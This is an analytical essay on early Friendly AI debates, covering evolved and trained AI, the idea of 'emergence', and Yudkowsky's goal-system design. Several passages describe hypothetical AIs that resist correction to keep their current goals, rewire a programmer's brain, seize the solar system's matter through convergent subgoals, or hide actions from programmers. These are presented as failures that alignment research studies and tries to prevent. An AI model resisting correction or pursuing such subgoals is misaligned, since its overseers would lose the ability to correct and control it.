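When Leitl raised evolved AI again in April 2001, Yudkowsky sent him links to the new Friendly AI document, including its section on directed evolution. There, Yudkowsky treated natural evolution as a special case of designing and testing in which no intelligence goes into the designs.

He accepted that evolution sometimes beats human engineers, because it can make a billion stupid attempts while people lose patience after a few dozen clever ones. He thought a fair comparison would need about as many human attempts as mutations, and that there had never been one. A fast AI could make such a comparison possible. Its transistors might switch at 2 billion cycles per second, compared with about 200 for a human synapse, so it could make an enormous number of attempts and put some thought into each. He called these attempts "atomically intelligent mutations".

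Yudkowsky used an imagined AI to compare ways of dividing computing power between thinking about changes and testing them. The AI has 1,000 units to use on improving itself, and each test of a proposed change takes 10. It can test one change after 990 units of thought, ten changes with 90 units of thought each, or a hundred blind mutations with no thought at all.

He left the answer open because it depends on how much an attempt improves with thought. The last column below is added to illustrate his example. It gives the success rate each attempt would need for a 90% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent and the test reliably recognises a success.

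| Attempts | Thought per attempt | Test per attempt | Success rate needed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 2.3% |

When a single deliberate change works nine times in ten, blind mutation therefore does better if more than about one random change in 44 is an improvement. Random changes to a large, intricate program are unlikely to help that often.

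The computing power needed for each test also limits how many blind mutations an AI can try. Suppose it has 1,000 units. If testing a change means running a whole AI through a full set of problems, and this takes 500 units, it can try only two blind mutations. It may as well test one change and use the other 500 units to think about it. If the change affects only a sorting routine, and a test takes a hundredth of a unit, the AI can try 100,000 blind mutations. This is why Yudkowsky expected evolution to suit only very small components. Natural evolution cannot work on components separately, so comparing ten livers requires ten whole people.

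He also expected evolution to suit "infant AIs", which have little intelligence to apply to each attempt. He found it hard to imagine a mature AI using directed evolution for anything bigger than quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm.

The arithmetic also shows why he still feared well-funded evolutionary projects. With ten times the hardware, the builder can test a thousand blind mutations, each of which needs only a 0.23% chance of success.

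The example doesn't fully answer Leitl, because it concerns an AI that can already think about its own design, and Leitl had asked where such an AI would come from. Yudkowsky conceded that infant AIs would need many near-blind mutations "to get anything done at all". His alternative to evolution for the earliest stage was still a team of human programmers, the method Leitl thought could not succeed.

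### Trained networks

The strongest AI systems of 2026 were very large neural networks whose builders set the connection strengths, or weights, using a method called gradient descent. The builders neither programmed the mind's workings themselves nor produced them with evolutionary algorithms.

Gradient descent starts with weights that are more or less random. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and uses calculus to work out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

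new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The computer does this for all the weights at once and repeats it a vast number of times.

Such a step doesn't fit anywhere on Yudkowsky's scale. It is far better than a blind mutation because the computer calculates which way to move each weight instead of guessing. But nobody has thought about the change or understood how it will affect the network's reasoning. The technique was already familiar in 2000, and both men underestimated how much it would achieve.

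Yudkowsky's case now centres on how opaque the resulting AIs are. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their online *Resources for Chapter 2* stresses that these systems are unlike traditional handcrafted software, although they run as code. In the book, they liken gradient descent to natural selection because gradient descent reinforces whatever internal patterns lead to successful outputs, and no human needs to know what those patterns are.

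Unlike evolution, gradient descent adjusts one network and does not need a competing population, so an argument that relies on random mutation does not automatically apply to it. The point that a score constrains behaviour more tightly than it constrains aims still applies, because gradient descent also uses a score.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, comes close to atomically intelligent mutation. It evolves computer programs using mutations written by a language model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

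The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program that is usually naive, and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the usual evolutionary loop that follows, in which the language model rewrites the better programs and the evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that the system also preserves variety, for example by keeping separate "island" populations.

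*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication routines and hardware circuit design among the things AlphaEvolve has improved. As Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, these components have a clear measure of success. But they are much bigger than quicksort, and the language model making the changes is well beyond the infant stage of AI. He was right that intelligent mutations would be worth the computation they require, but wrong that a capable AI would have little use for evolution, because on some problems it is a good use of computation to make many fairly intelligent attempts and test them reliably.

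Designing the test itself takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring schemes that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If it takes months to specify a good answer to a mathematical problem, an evaluator for benevolence seems a long way off.

AlphaEvolve does little to support Leitl on feasibility. Gradient descent produced the language model that supplies the system's intelligence, and evolution only searches for better programs with that model's help. The system is evidence that evolution is useful to someone who already has a capable AI.

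### How the forecasts fared

Leitl's negative forecast was the best one in the exchange, since nobody, SIAI included, explicitly programmed a powerful mind. He was also right that hardware would outpace human software design, and that the method that worked would produce something its builders could not certify as safe. But that method was neither of the two he named. Neural networks borrow loosely from the brain, but their builders did not follow his proposal to reproduce its development.

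Yudkowsky was right that breeding whole minds by blind mutation would be inefficient. His worry about money also proved sound if "evolutionary" is replaced by "grown", because projects with enormous amounts of hardware built powerful minds without designing what went on inside them. De Garis was wrong about the method and the date but right that people could build something too complex for them to design.

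The success of gradient descent also shows a weakness in Leitl's rules. They applied to code that evolves machine instructions, but training a neural network changes only its weights, so the rules would not have covered the most powerful systems of 2026. His idea of tightening enforcement as single installations grew would have held up better if he had applied it to computing power in general, because a limit on hardware does not depend on guessing which method will work.

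## What "emergence" explained and what it could promise

Someone who evolves an AI has a scoring test, so people can argue about what the test rewards. Builders of self-organising systems, who expected intelligence and sometimes good behaviour to "emerge", often had nothing comparable. Whether that expectation had any value depends on what they meant by "emerge".

### Two meanings

In CFAI, Yudkowsky separated two uses of "emergence." The word sometimes refers to a high-level pattern that low-level rules produce, and sometimes to anything that arises in a system without deliberate design. A traffic jam fits both descriptions, because it comes from drivers adjusting their speed to the car in front, and nobody planned it. An adding circuit fits only the first, because an engineer arranged simple switches, none of which can add, into a circuit that can. Arguments about Friendliness were usually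 about undesigned properties.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the low-level facts even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the low-level principles. Goertzel meant something close to the weak kind. He defined unpredictable emergence as behaviour of a whole system that people could in principle predict from its parts, but only with an extremely difficult computation (quoted in Michael Wilson, *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, 2005).

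### The blank check

Yudkowsky admitted to a prejudice against emergence, which he blamed on seeing the idea abused so much. Science fiction was full of computers that woke up once they became complex enough, while his own attempt to design a mind had shown him how hard it would be to build one on purpose. He called the abuse a "blank check" that let people suppose any trait they had seen in a mind would emerge in an AI too, even if producing that trait in humans had taken a specific selection pressure or ages of accumulated adaptation.

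In 2001 Yudkowsky was complaining mainly about people who predicted that an AI might develop a lust for power, however Friendly its design, because such things emerge. This kind of prediction is easy to make and impossible to disprove. Designers can't act on it either, because it doesn't identify which part will go wrong. Yudkowsky granted that such a prediction can still be correct, but he wanted a specific, concrete scenario, especially where natural selection already explains the trait. If selection explains why humans seek power, their doing so isn't evidence that complexity alone makes a mind seek it.

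The same reasoning counts against hopes of emergent benevolence. Selection also explains much of human kindness, for example towards relatives and people one will meet again, so kind humans are no evidence that complexity makes a mind kind. Goertzel later thought it possible that enough real-world intelligence tends to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would discourage a mind from squashing others. A builder who relied on this possibility would face the problem Yudkowsky described, that if "emergence" fits a kind AI, a cruel one and an indifferent one equally well, it gives no reason to expect any of them.

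Yudkowsky later made the same complaint about AI builders. In his essay "The Futility of Emergence" (2007), he suggested deleting the word "emergence" to see what is lost. Saying that intelligence is an emergent product of neurons adds nothing to saying that it is a product of neurons. He had no objection to saying that one thing emerges from another if the speaker has a detailed model of how. One defender of the word replied that it is useful for marking behaviour that we know follows from certain rules even though we can't do the calculation. Most of chemistry follows from quantum mechanics in this way. That seems right, but the label doesn't give us the result of the calculation.

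"Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" (2008) recounts a conversation with an enthusiast who liked neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that our ignorance of how a network works can't be what makes it work. He added that anyone who built an AI without understanding it would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome. Neural networks later proved to be the right technology, but their success didn't answer this objection about predicting outcomes.

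### Would an AI come to prefer curiosity?

CFAI works through one supposed emergent failure in detail. A Friendly AI would be curious because knowledge helps it help people, which makes curiosity a subgoal. People kept asking Yudkowsky whether the AI might find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness and make it the supergoal instead. He replied by asking what "interesting" could mean inside a machine.

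Emergent curiosity might mean that the AI gets pulses of positive feedback, like the pleasure a person gets from solving a chess problem. The pulses could strengthen thoughts about curiosity until those thoughts took over, or the AI could start choosing whatever brought more pulses. Yudkowsky thought both versions wrongly assumed a human brain. In his design, a rule of thumb that works well may get more computing time, but this doesn't change what the AI counts as desirable. The AI chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its supergoal, and it doesn't anticipate pleasure.

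Alternatively, "interesting" might mean "desirable". The AI would then have a second measure of what is desirable, separate from Friendliness, and Yudkowsky couldn't see where this measure would come from.

He gave a similar answer about habits. In his example, a programmer asks the AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks, then asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen" because it has got used to starting with "six". He chose a mistake that a human wouldn't make so that nobody would be tempted to read malice into it. An AI that understood the risk would want to prevent such errors, since they don't serve its goals. The exception was a habit that affected the AI's decisions about changing its own goals. This could cause a catastrophic failure, so he wanted the AI to think through every such decision consciously.

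These answers are persuasive for the design Yudkowsky had in mind, but they don't apply to every AI. He conceded in passing that the "strength" of a thought might make sense in a neural network, and that feedback there can wipe out whole systems of thought. Someone who worries that a trained network will come to value curiosity for its own sake can therefore describe the kind of mechanism he had asked for.

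### A curious AI that chooses compassion

Four years later, Loosemore (2005) argued for optimism in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* by imagining an AI whose only built-in motive is curiosity. The AI reads its own blueprint and learns that its pleasure in discovery comes from a single module. It then realises that it could add modules to make itself enjoy anything, and has to decide what to enjoy.

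Loosemore argued that some motives an AI might choose, such as a passion for paperclips or complete amorality, carry a risk that it will sooner or later wipe out all sentient life, while compassion for sentient beings would more or less remove that risk by limiting its later experiments on itself. He thought the AI would be "slightly inclined" to choose compassion, because it would understand that its own thinking and feeling were products of earlier sentient beings. It would then shut down rival AIs until it could redesign their motives too, so the first AI's slight inclination would decide everyone's future.

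Atkins had already asked where in its workings an AI that wants only paperclips would decide to override that want. Loosemore answered that he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, regretted it afterwards, and would have switched off his anger permanently if he could. He said this wish came from pure self-knowledge and required no additional motive.

But a father who regrets shouting at his son already cares about his son. The curious AI has no such second motive, and Loosemore himself said it had no criteria either way, so it has no reason to lean even slightly towards compassion. Curiosity might lead it to keep people around as objects of study, but that is very different from compassion. Loosemore didn't think the outcome was inevitable, and he wanted the list to examine the AI's choice more closely, but he hadn't explained why benevolence would be likely.

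### What Goertzel expected to emerge

Goertzel is less open to the charge of promising unspecified results, because he said which structures he expected. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel — Emergence, Reduction & Artificial Intelligence*, he formalised emergence in an early book as the patterns that appear in a combination of things but in none of them separately. He named some of those patterns in *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), where he argued that hierarchical and heterarchical networks, which together make up what he called the dual network, appear throughout psychology. In vision, for example, processes that detect lines feed processes that detect shapes, which feed processes that detect whole scenes. He also argued that an AI could not represent knowledge adequately without a self, and that it might need a social life among other AIs to develop one.

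A highly capable AI with no layered perception, or with nothing resembling a self, would count against these claims. They also gave him something to aim for as an engineer. He had decided that Webmind was too complicated, and in 2004 he told the AGI list that he wanted Novamente to have the simplest design from which all the diverse phenomena of mind would emerge. A builder can check whether the expected structures have appeared and change the parts if they haven't.

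This is a good reply to the complaint that emergence explains nothing. But it gives little reason to expect benevolence, because the structures concern how a mind organises what it knows, and a mind with both networks and a self could still want almost anything.

### Loosemore's complex-systems argument

Loosemore thought the designers were the ones relying on faith. *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005), posted to SL4 that September, sets out his case in five steps. He wrote it exasperated that Yudkowsky had taken his case for an argument about chaos theory.

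1. Build a system out of many simple elements that compute a little, exchange messages and adapt. It will usually behave chaotically, and sometimes it will get stuck in one state. A few such systems show lasting order, and Loosemore called only these Complex, with a capital C.
2. Nobody can derive this order mathematically from the rules that the elements follow. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns crawl across the grid, and others fire off crawling patterns at regular intervals. Loosemore held that nobody will ever find a function that takes the rules and produces a description of all the regular forms.
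3. A working AGI has to form its own concepts and connect them to the world through its senses and actions. The parts that do this adapt to one another and to the environment, so the AGI is very likely to be Complex.
4. Designers see that good thinking resembles Bayesian reasoning, which means revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and they make this the basic mechanism of their AI. But Complex systems as a whole tend to behave very differently from their parts. An AI with Bayesian parts that was also Bayesian as a whole would be a freak.
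5. So designers can't be sure what they will get until a complete AI has grown up in a real environment, and looking for an absolute guarantee of Friendliness is a waste of time.

Loosemore did not rule out evidence of Friendliness that falls short of a guarantee. He also softened the third step a year later, writing that there were overwhelming indications that a full Bayesian AGI would be Complex, but that it might turn out otherwise (Loosemore 2006, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*).

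The Game of Life both supports and undermines his argument. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Yet hobbyists have built working computers inside the game by using a small set of patterns whose collisions they understood and keeping everything else out of the way. So designers may be able to build a particular system that does what they want even if they can't predict what an arbitrary system will do.

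### The replies

Yudkowsky asked for one example of a technical understanding from this field that helps anyone predict specific outcomes better than chance. He also bet that he could explain how an ideal Bayesian reasoner with infinite computing power would handle any three subtleties of real-world intelligence that Loosemore named.

Loosemore thought this supported his point. Ptolemy's followers could account for any movement of a planet by adding more epicycles, which are circles that ride on other circles, but they were still wrong about what was going on. Yudkowsky's answer, which Loosemore quoted the next day, was that if planets move in ellipses but ellipses take too much computation, an astronomer may well use epicycles as an approximation, but should still know about the ellipses. He used Bayesian theory as a standard for measuring a mind. It could help someone build one without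 giving them a design, much as understanding lift helps someone build an aeroplane.

Loosemore and his opponents were partly addressing different questions. He accepted that an infinitely large computer could reason in this way, but wanted to know what would happen in a real one that had to learn its own concepts. He challenged them to show such a system working without Complexity. They couldn't, but he had no working AGI either.

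Wilson, who was looking for a practical design that would fit SIAI's requirements, replied more directly to the claim about guarantees. He needed only an AI's optimisation targets, the outcomes it was working towards, to stay within certain bounds, and didn't mind how Complex the rest of it was. He didn't need to predict what the AI would think or do, and he agreed that predicting much more than that would be impossible. He proposed to limit how the components could interact, as people do when they build computers in the Game of Life.

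Wilson also conceded that someone probably could build an AI by relying on emergence, with enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but SIAI claimed this would be a "really bad idea". If a guarantee proved impossible, Wilson was prepared to go ahead with the best probabilistic methods, perhaps after finding ways to make humans more intelligent. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) started from that fallback in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They thought a guarantee unlikely and looked for ways to improve the odds.

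Wilson's reply works only if a designer can separate the targets from the Complex parts. An AI that aims to help people depends on its learned concept of a person, and Loosemore expected learning concepts to make the system Complex. Wilson acknowledged that nobody yet had a design that met the requirements and could run on a real computer.

### Experiments instead of proofs

Loosemore's alternative was to experiment. In October 2005, he proposed software that would let a researcher build 100 different cognitive systems, give them the same data, compare their behaviour, and move on to another 100 the following week. In a 2007 paper, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, he called this kind of research "theoretical psychology". Its purpose was to discover by systematic trial how local mechanisms affect overall performance, since nobody could calculate those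 effects.

Wilson doubted that this approach was new or would be so fast. Lenat had already tried hundreds of hand-made rules of thumb in Eurisko, along with many changes to its structure. People need time to invent designs, so 100 designs invented in a week would have to be very simple or very similar.

Loosemore wanted to test motives in the same way. He would put small AIs with different motivational systems into simple virtual worlds, then watch how they cooperated, how they reacted to threats, and whether their motives broke down. Wilson found the idea reasonable in outline and similar to what Goertzel favoured, but "ridiculously unsafe" as a way to arrive at a Friendly AI. Small AIs in a toy world pose little danger themselves, but it is risky to assume that the motives that kept them peaceful will also keep an AI with far more options peaceful.

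### Many weak constraints

Loosemore wanted these motives to be separate from what he called the goal stack, the explicit goals and subgoals an AI is currently working on. He argued on the AGI list that a goal stack works for an instruction like "put a red pyramid on a green block", but not for "Improve Thyself", because the AI would have to interpret the phrase and could do so in any number of ways. He preferred broad tendencies like those of humans, who generally try to improve themselves without obsessing over it.

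Loosemore later explained these tendencies in terms of weak constraints, an idea from neural-network research of the 1980s. When someone looks at a scene, a thousand clues each slightly favour one interpretation. No single clue has to be satisfied, and the network settles on the interpretation that fits most of them. He argued that an AI with motives of this kind would not drug everybody to make them happy, because the plan would conflict with a huge number of other things it knew about people and their wants. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he dismissed the whole class of scenarios in which an AI programmed to be friendly does something like this as logically incoherent.

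Loosemore also expected such motives to be hard to damage. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, he compared the chance of a cosmic ray making the AI violent with the chance of one giving a person a working third arm.

The argument depends on the constraints failing independently. Suppose eleven equally weighted constraints vote on a plan, and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000. If they all come from the same misleading lesson, they will be wrong together one time in ten, and adding thousands more from the same source won't help. People also disagree about what is good for them, so somebody has to decide how much each constraint counts.

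Another member of the AGI list objected that Loosemore's system had no way to improve its own overall efficiency. This made it safer but also meant it couldn't be a seed AI. Anybody who wanted it to improve itself would add such a mechanism, which would then be a single point of failure for Friendliness.

### Unpredictable, arbitrary or dangerous

Loosemore's argument and Goertzel's definition both support the claim that emergent behaviour is hard to predict. If Loosemore was right, a hand-designed AGI would also be hard to predict, so this claim alone is no reason to prefer designed goals. Behaviour that is hard to predict can still follow regular patterns. Nobody can calculate a traffic jam from the rules of driving, but jams look much the same everywhere. Loosemore said that the same global patterns keep turning up in systems with enormously different rules, and someone could learn by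 experiment which ones to expect.

The blank-check complaint removes one reason to expect benevolence, but it doesn't establish that emergent goals are arbitrary, meaning unconnected to what the builder wanted. To establish that, Yudkowsky also needed his argument that intelligence doesn't bring benign goals with it, and he needed to show that nothing else in the process favours them. He would have to show this last point separately for each method, because an AI that people correct every day is under different pressures from one that organises itself unattended.

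Arbitrary goals could still be harmless, so the case for danger depends on what CFAI calls convergent subgoals, which are useful for so many supergoals that they appear without anyone designing them. An AI with almost any open-ended goal can achieve more of it by becoming more effective and by making sure that some capable entity with the same goals continues to exist. Turning all the matter in the solar system into computers would often help a little too, and an AI that places no value on what is already there has no reason not to do it. Yudkowsky noted exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to end its own existence, or one with a task that it can finish once and for all. He also insisted that convergent subgoals can't override Friendliness in an AI that has it. This argument provides the kind of concrete mechanism that Yudkowsky himself demanded, and it applies even when an AI's goal is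 well known, as with a superintelligence that wants only to win at chess.

Weak constraints were in effect an answer to this argument, since an AI that isn't trying to maximise anything has no use for the whole solar system. But in a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improvement removes irrationalities and vulnerabilities from any AI, whether it began as a neural network, an evolved program or a theorem-prover. All of them would end up as rational economic agents, which always take the action they expect to bring the most of what they value. If so, an AI with loose, human-like motives would be safe only until it began to redesign itself.

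## What an explicitly designed goal system was

Omohundro's rational economic agent is close to the AI that Yudkowsky had designed on paper six years earlier. Yudkowsky accepted that a self-improving AI would pursue its goals efficiently. He looked for safety in how the AI understood those goals and in its readiness to accept corrections. He divided the problem into content (which decisions are Friendly), acquisition (how an AI can learn this) and structure (why it would want to learn it). He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but anyone building a general AI would have to solve it anyway, because it resembles learning any other skill. Structure was specific to Friendly AI and takes up most of his design.

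### Supergoals, beliefs and decisions

The foundation is what Yudkowsky called a cleanly causal goal system. It contains supergoals, beliefs and decisions, and nothing else. A subgoal in such a system is just a belief that one event will lead to another, and "desirable" means "leads to the supergoal". The AI chooses between actions with two formulas:

value of an outcome = sum, over all supergoals, of (how far the outcome fulfils the supergoal × how desirable the supergoal is)

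desirability of an action = sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome if the AI takes the action × value of the outcome)

The system takes the action with the highest total desirability. If its only supergoal is worth 100 and is either achieved or not, an action with a 30% chance of achieving it has a desirability of 30.

The same arithmetic sets the value of intermediate steps. In one of his examples, taking action A scores 23.75 and not taking it scores 8.94, so A is worth 14.81 more. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is worth 83% of that difference, or 12.29. If the goal behind A then loses value and the difference shrinks to 10.06, the event's value drops to 8.35.

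Friendliness is the only top-level supergoal, an arrangement that Goertzel disputed. The AI's other goals are desirable only if they lead to Friendliness, so Friendliness doesn't have to overrule them.

Programmers might want a young AI to spend its time improving itself rather than helping whoever happens to be in the room. Yudkowsky ruled out the shortcut of making self-improvement a second supergoal with a higher value. He wanted the programmers to work out why they cared about self-improvement and to give the AI that reason: a more capable Friendly AI could later do people more good. If self-improvement ever stopped serving that purpose, the AI would stop valuing it.

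### A subgoal that loses its point

An AI with a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor has the goal of making a loud noise. During a storm, it notices that flashes of light are often followed by bangs. It is 80% confident that the flashes cause the bangs, and it estimates that, if they do, a flash produces a bang 95% of the time. It can make its own flash with the monitor.

Yudkowsky gave the noise a value of 100 and each flash a value of −1. The desirability of flashing the monitor is therefore 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75, so the AI flashes it, but nothing happens.

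Now imagine 100 possible worlds. The AI's theory is true in 80 of them, and in 4 of those 80 the flash fails to produce a bang anyway. The theory is false in the other 20, where there is no bang either. Silence means the AI must be in one of these 24 worlds, and its theory is true in only 4 of them, so its confidence falls to 17%. Another flash is still worth trying, but a second silence finishes the idea off:

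| Silent flashes so far | Confidence that flashes cause bangs | Desirability of flashing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 75 |
| 1 | 17% | 14.8 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.06 |

(Yudkowsky's own figures also allow for a real lightning bolt striking at the right moment, which barely changes them.)

The AI still assigns the noise the same value as before, but it no longer assigns any value to flashing the monitor. This change required no equivalent of pain or boredom. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a system in which value spreads between things that merely occur together, where the AI would come to value the flashes and keep flashing the monitor all night.

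Under the same arithmetic, the AI can stay curious even though curiosity usually leads nowhere, as long as the programmers are honest about the odds. Suppose they tell the AI, with 98% confidence, that exploring succeeds only about once in a thousand tries, but that the benefit is huge when it does. After 1,694 failures in a row, the AI would still be 90% confident in this claim, and it would take 8,483 failures to bring its confidence down to 1%.

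### Programmer affirmations

A young AI can't work out for itself that curiosity is useful, or that a particular action is unFriendly, so the programmers tell it. Yudkowsky called such statements programmer affirmations. The AI treats each affirmation as evidence, much as it treats a camera reading, and estimates how likely the programmers would be to type it if it were false.

In his example the AI is 90% sure that some action, X, is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds:

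| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer says that X is unFriendly, the AI must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. The statement raises the AI's confidence that it should not do X from 10% to 99.9%. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises from 90% to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions.

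The sentence gets nearly all of its force from the 9, which comes from assuming that programmers wrongly condemn a Friendly action one time in 10,000. If they did so one time in ten, the 9 would become 9,000, and the same sentence would leave the AI undecided at 50%.

At first the AI has only the programmers' word for how reliable they are. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular but pointed out that the AI can check it against experience. Suppose the programmers label many statements 99% certain, either because they are nervous or to make the statements sound more binding, and one in five turns out to be wrong. The AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%, and the programmers can't restore the lost emphasis by exaggerating more.

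A deliberate lie would do far more damage than a mistake. An AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic would have to suspect everything else they had told it, including the methods they had taught it for detecting lies.

### External reference semantics

Affirmations are only useful if the AI thinks it could be wrong about its supergoal. Yudkowsky gave the example of a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer objects that this isn't what "love" meant, the AI rejects the correction because changing its goal would result in fewer copies.

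If an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one, it can predict that its future self will pursue all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees. Judged by the three goals it has now, refusing is therefore better.

Making the programmer's satisfaction with the goal system the real supergoal is an obvious fix, but it would lead the AI to propose rewiring the programmer's brain to maximize that satisfaction.

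Yudkowsky's solution was external reference semantics. The AI treats the description of Friendliness in its memory as its best guess about something outside itself. Rewriting the description to make it easier to satisfy wouldn't change the thing it describes, so the AI gains nothing by doing so. But it does have reason to accept a more accurate description. If the programmer worded the goal badly and says "that's not what I meant", the AI learns that its description was wrong and can correct it.

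The AI also counts its doubt about the description of Friendliness when it evaluates a plan. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. This doubt makes little difference to most choices because it applies equally to every option, but it matters when an action would cut the AI off from further information. The AI may have no idea what the description gets wrong, but it can see that it is more likely to correct any error if it can still ask.

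Yudkowsky warned that a programmer could build a superficial imitation of probabilistic goals by attaching numbers to several goals, letting certain signals raise or lower them, and calling the numbers probabilities. Such an AI will end up pursuing the signals unless it treats them as evidence about something else.

### Shaper/anchor semantics

A sufficiently advanced AI could predict anything the programmers might type, so asking them would teach it nothing new. Yudkowsky called this point the Bayesian Boundary. An AI that had only collected the programmers' judgments would be left with any mistakes in them, so he also wanted it to learn how people arrive at their judgments.

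He called the causes of a moral belief its shapers. Suppose somebody proposes that an AI give half weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P. Most listeners would reject this at once because they see no reason for it. If the proposer persists, the listeners will say that people are morally equal. If the proposer then claims that these people deserve it because they give 90% of all mime performances, the listeners can check whether that is true. The belief in equality is one shaper here. The habit of demanding a special reason for special treatment is a deeper one, and an AI that has learned it can judge cases nobody has mentioned.

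Shapers also allow the AI to correct a verdict that rests on a factual mistake. Yudkowsky imagined a planet bitterly divided over which side of the road people should drive on. Both factions ultimately want to save lives, but one believes that driving on the left causes fewer accidents and the other believes that driving on the right does. Suppose a programmer from the first faction tells a traffic-control AI that cars belong on the left, but accident figures show that the right is safer. An AI that had stored only the verdict would send cars to the left, while one that had learned the reason for it would keep the concern for life, replace the false belief and send them to the right.

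People often can't give the reasons for their judgements, so programmers use an anchor to mark a judgement whose causes they don't fully know. Suppose they tell the AI not to read private letters and justify this with a bad argument about delays to the post. Without an anchor, the AI would drop the rule once it recognised that the argument was bad. The anchor leads it to conclude that there is probably a better reason that the programmers couldn't express, so it keeps some of its reluctance and looks for that reason.

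The method depended on telling good shapers from bad ones. Fear, vanity and rationalisation also shape moral beliefs, and an AI that copied those would be no improvement. Yudkowsky expected the AI to reject them because it would start with a preference for altruism and against rationalisation. He thought the source of that preference shouldn't matter, as long as the AI had it. But the programmers would have to supply it, so even this design needed some moral content to be right at the start.

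### Causal validity semantics

Shapers can't repair a fault in the machinery that uses them. To address such faults, Yudkowsky proposed causal validity semantics, in which the AI treats its whole design as the result of a historical process and checks that process for errors.

He compared this to correcting a typing error. Someone means to type "friendly" and gets as far as "fr" when a stray "q" appears. The typist should briefly consider whether "frqendly" might be better but, without a reason to think so, deletes the "q" and carries on. The AI should treat a programmer's bug the same way, along with a flaw in the architecture that makes it act differently from what its designers intended. It should work out what they were trying to build and rewrite itself accordingly.

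Causal validity semantics would cover mistakes that external reference semantics can't. For example, programmers might build an AI that treats their statements as evidence about Friendliness, without ever having thought of shapers. Their statements would be true but incomplete, and an AI that can question only its goal text can't represent that omission. An AI with causal validity semantics could decide that its programmers would have included shapers if they had thought of them. In principle, it could even agree with programmers who had come to regret causal validity semantics.

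Yudkowsky returned to the AI that wants to turn the universe into copies of its programmer. With causal validity semantics, it accepts correction because it knows that its goals are supposed to result from what a sane programmer wanted. But by then it has already converted the Midwest, which shows that willingness to accept correction is of little use if an AI acts before anyone can correct it. In a final version, the AI has also learned to be cautious about drastic actions. It reasons that a ten-second delay would do little harm if it is right, so it asks before acting.

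The underlying principle is that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky saw that, applied without limit, this rule would invalidate every value, including any reason to apply the rule. The programmers' values came from their upbringing and from evolution, evolution came from chemistry, and nothing in the early universe was valid. His answer was to have the goal system as a whole evaluate its parts and its history, as human philosophers do, though he admitted he was "slightly shaky" on the details. A system can approve of itself and still be wrong, so this answer also depends on the starting values being roughly right.

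### Laws and source code

The common caricature of this proposal is a list of unbreakable commandments, like the Three Laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being, and in one story a robot's brain can't remain stable without it. Yudkowsky called the idea a "pipe dream". A programmer controls the code, but the AI's thoughts are built on top of the code, and no language makes it hard to form an unfriendly sentence.

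He went further and argued that source code has "no privileged status" to an AI that understands where the code came from. A line of code shows only that a programmer once thought it was a good idea. If the programmers want the AI to crave ice cream, writing the craving into the code will work no better in the long run than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the keyboard. This argument assumes that the AI can rewrite itself. Whether its goals would survive the rewriting is a separate dispute.

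Commandments also multiply, because if the AI sees no point in a prohibition, the programmers have to add a second one to stop it from removing the first. Soon they have to fear every increase in the AI's intelligence, because any new line of thought might let it get around the prohibitions. Yudkowsky called this the Adversarial Swamp.

He did keep some firm rules, which he called ethical injunctions. For example, a young AI should never hide its actions from its programmers, even if it thinks it has found an exception, because it is more likely to be wrong about the exception than right. But the rule is a subgoal, the AI is told the real reason for it, and a far more intelligent AI could outgrow it.

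The AI would also have some provisional content, namely that it shouldn't cause involuntary pain or death and should try to do what people ask. Yudkowsky offered this as a first guess for the AI to improve on. He thought that, with a good enough structure, a teacher who had no ethical theory and answered the AI's questions on gut instinct might produce the same Friendly AI as an expert.

"Designed", then, referred to a structure for finding goals. This brings SIAI closer to the builders who wanted to teach an AI its values, since both expected the AI to learn from people. SIAI differed in demanding that the builders decide beforehand what the AI would treat those lessons as evidence of.

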